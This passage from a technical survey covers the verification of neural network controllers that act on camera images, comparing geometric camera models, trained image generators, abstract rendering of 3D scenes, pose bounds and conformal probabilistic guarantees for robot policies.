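*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) represents the camera itself as a ReLU network with hand-chosen weights. The camera is on an aircraft approaching a runway, and its image has 16 by 16 pixels, each either black or white, showing only the runway's two edge lines. Perspective involves division by distance, which ReLUs cannot compute exactly. The paper avoids this division by describing the aircraft's state by where the lines' endpoints appear in the image. Whether a line crosses a given pixel then depends only on sums and signs, which 68 ReLUs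 per pixel and line can compute exactly.

An ordinary verifier can check this camera network joined to the controller. Santa Cruz and Shoukry divide the states into 4,096 cubes and compute how much the action may vary within a cube before the aircraft could reach an unsafe state. They then check that the controller stays within that limit. The check took 76 seconds per cube on average, so all the cubes would take about three and a half days. The safety analysis covered 20 steps, or two seconds of flight.

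*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies a taxiing aircraft and replaces its camera with a trained image generator. The generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two free numbers for variations such as how visible the centre-line dashes are. The generator and controller together form a network with only four inputs. The verifier divides the aircraft's states into cells, bounds the steering angle in each, and finds every cell from which the aircraft might leave the runway. It proved that, for all images the generator can produce, the aircraft stays on the runway and gets close to the centre line within a few seconds.

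To make this possible, *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) shrank the images from 200 by 360 pixels in colour to 8 by 16 in grey, reducing 216,000 values to 128. The controller was designed for the small images, so the shrinking doesn't invalidate the proof, but it limits the detail available to the controller. The generator is a more serious weakness, because the verified network imitates a larger generator that was trained on 10,000 images of one 200-metre stretch of runway in a flight simulator.

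Katz and colleagues measure the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator can produce. This helps to choose between generators, but it can't establish that a generator covers a new image. As noted earlier, the same objection applies to all learned sets.

The generator's two free numbers also have no direct physical meaning, so an engineer can't tell which conditions a given range of values covers. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) train an image model whose free inputs are physical quantities, such as lighting, so the certificate applies to a stated range of conditions. The model reproduced unseen simulator images more accurately than earlier generators with up to 130 times as many parameters.

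Their verifier first searches for unsafe runs by simulation, then computes forward bounds and splits the range of states where the bounds are too loose. If a case is still undecided, it bounds several steps together, which keeps the link between them, or works backwards from the unsafe states. On an emergency-braking task with an existing generator, it decided every part of the state space, including the 38% that the best earlier verifier had left undecided. On a colour version of the task with the new image model, it decided over 80%. The decided regions include those where the search found an unsafe run, so the share proved safe is smaller.

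The proof allows for conditions that change at every step, although they stayed constant within each training run. It is therefore stricter than necessary for lighting that changes slowly.

A fourth approach computes bounds directly from a three-dimensional scene. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses scenes represented as Gaussian splats, which are large collections of soft, coloured blobs. It computes bounds that hold for every picture a camera could take from a continuous range of positions. The method was as precise as the only earlier one of this kind, which used mesh scenes, and 2 to 14 times faster. It provides the bounds needed for the first step of the loop in scenes too complex to divide into a few flat objects.

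| Source of the images | What the image bounds cover | What a real camera may add |
|---|---|---|
| Moving objects with masks (Estornell and colleagues) | Every image that the blending formula gives | Shadows, changing light, movement in depth |
| Ideal camera (Santa Cruz and Shoukry) | Black-and-white pictures of two runway lines | Noise, grey levels, lens errors, other objects |
| Trained generator (Katz and colleagues) | Every image that the small generator produces | Any image that the generator misses |
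| Image model with physical inputs (Akinwande and colleagues) | Every image that the model produces for the stated conditions | Errors in the learned images, other conditions |
| Three-dimensional scene (Li and colleagues) | Every view of the reconstructed scene | Errors in the reconstruction, later changes to the scene |

None of these is sound on its own for a real camera. The small ball suggested earlier to cover the mismatch between computed and real pictures would need to be large enough for every state and condition the system can meet. A geometric model still has an advantage over a learned one, because its assumptions are explicit and can be checked one by one.

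### From the picture back to the state

A certificate stated in terms of the true state is hard to use on a robot that doesn't know its state. The robot has to work backwards from the image it receives to the set of places where it might be. Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff address this in *Perception with Guarantees* (2026), which, according to Huang and colleagues, bounds the estimated camera pose (position and orientation) from the camera image.

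If such bounds always contain the true pose, they can serve as the starting set for the loop and limit the error of a controller that acts on the estimate. In the cart example, an estimate that is wrong by at most 0.2 metres leads to a movement that is wrong by at most 0.1 metres, which is the error assumed there. The analysis after the pose estimate then involves only a few numbers instead of thousands of pixels. But the bounds depend on a model that connects poses to pictures, so the difficulty with real cameras remains.

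### A guarantee with a stated probability

Policies for robot arms often use image networks far larger than the controllers of Estornell and colleagues. In the bowl-and-drawer test described earlier, Huang and colleagues therefore bounded only the small network that follows a frozen image network. A linear layer compresses the image network's output from 1,024 numbers to 32.

In 95% of the held-out states, displacing the camera changed none of the 32 numbers by more than 0.24. Set-based training places a box of that half-width around each training example and propagates it through the small network that follows the compression. Each propagated set is a zonotope, which contains every point formed by adding fixed vectors to a centre, with each vector multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. Linear layers map zonotopes exactly, while each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative adds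 one vector to cover the approximation error. The training loss penalises the width of the final set once it exceeds a target.

The table compares four ways to continue training the same policy. The middle column shows the limit on the change in action that holds with 99% probability (median of three runs). The last column shows the width from bound propagation divided by the largest change an attack found inside the same box.

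| Training | 99% limit on the change in action | Bound divided by attack |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.191 | 933 |
| Same action required from both camera views | 0.201 | 935 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.138 | 1,224 |
| Set-based | 0.111 | 16 |

Adversarial training reduced the changes that occur in practice but left the provable bounds useless, much as Gowal and colleagues' results for classifiers would suggest. One of its three runs also fell below the required 85% success rate.

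The compression turned out to be necessary. When Huang and colleagues applied set-based training to all 1,024 numbers, the best policy succeeded in only about half of its attempts. Even with 32 numbers, the method doesn't yet work on every task. In a separate test on ten tasks, set-based training reached the required success rate on three, and the comparison method reached it on one. On the bowl task, the only one where both qualified, the set-based limit was slightly larger in that test (0.293 against 0.250).

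The 99% limit comes from conformal calibration, a statistical method that needs no bounds on the network. The limit is the second-largest of 200 scores, each the largest change in action over the stored states of one situation. If a new situation comes from the same source as the other 200, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 201. It exceeds the limit only if it ranks in the top two, which happens with probability 2/201, or just under 1%. On 100 further situations, the share within the limit was between 99% and 100%.

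The argument holds for any network and any shape of distribution, provided that situations and camera poses are drawn in the same way during calibration and use. The 99% is an average over situations, so the limit could be exceeded much more often in a particular kind of scene, such as one with the bowl near the edge of the picture.

A worst-case version would need a proof that the 32 numbers stay inside the box for every permitted pose. The measured box can't replace that proof, because in one of the three runs 24% of the test situations fell outside it. Huang and colleagues identify such a proof as the step that would bring the method closer to an end-to-end guarantee.

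### Worst case or probability

The worst-case proof by Estornell and colleagues holds without exception for every starting state in the range if its model is right, but it covers only a few steps of a small simulated system. The probabilistic limit applies to a policy that manipulates objects using camera images, but about 1% of situations may exceed it.

Using the published 99% limit as the action error in a reachability computation would not join the two, because an arm that acts on altered images drifts into states that aren't among the stored ones. The computation would also need a model of how the arm, the bowl and the drawer interact.

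A conformal guarantee can cover the whole control loop if each score is computed from a complete episode. Suppose an engineer runs 200 episodes, each with a random camera pose, and records each episode's smallest distance between the arm and any obstacle. The probability that the arm comes closer to an obstacle in a new episode than in any of the 200 is at most 1/201, or about 0.5%. This guarantee applies to safety in the true state and requires neither bounds on the images nor a formula for the dynamics. Huang and colleagues didn't compute such a score.

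Like the limit on actions, this guarantee wouldn't cover an attacker who chooses the camera's pose. It also requires more episodes as the permitted risk shrinks. A permitted risk of one in 10,000 takes 9,999 episodes, which is feasible in a simulator but hardly feasible on a real arm.
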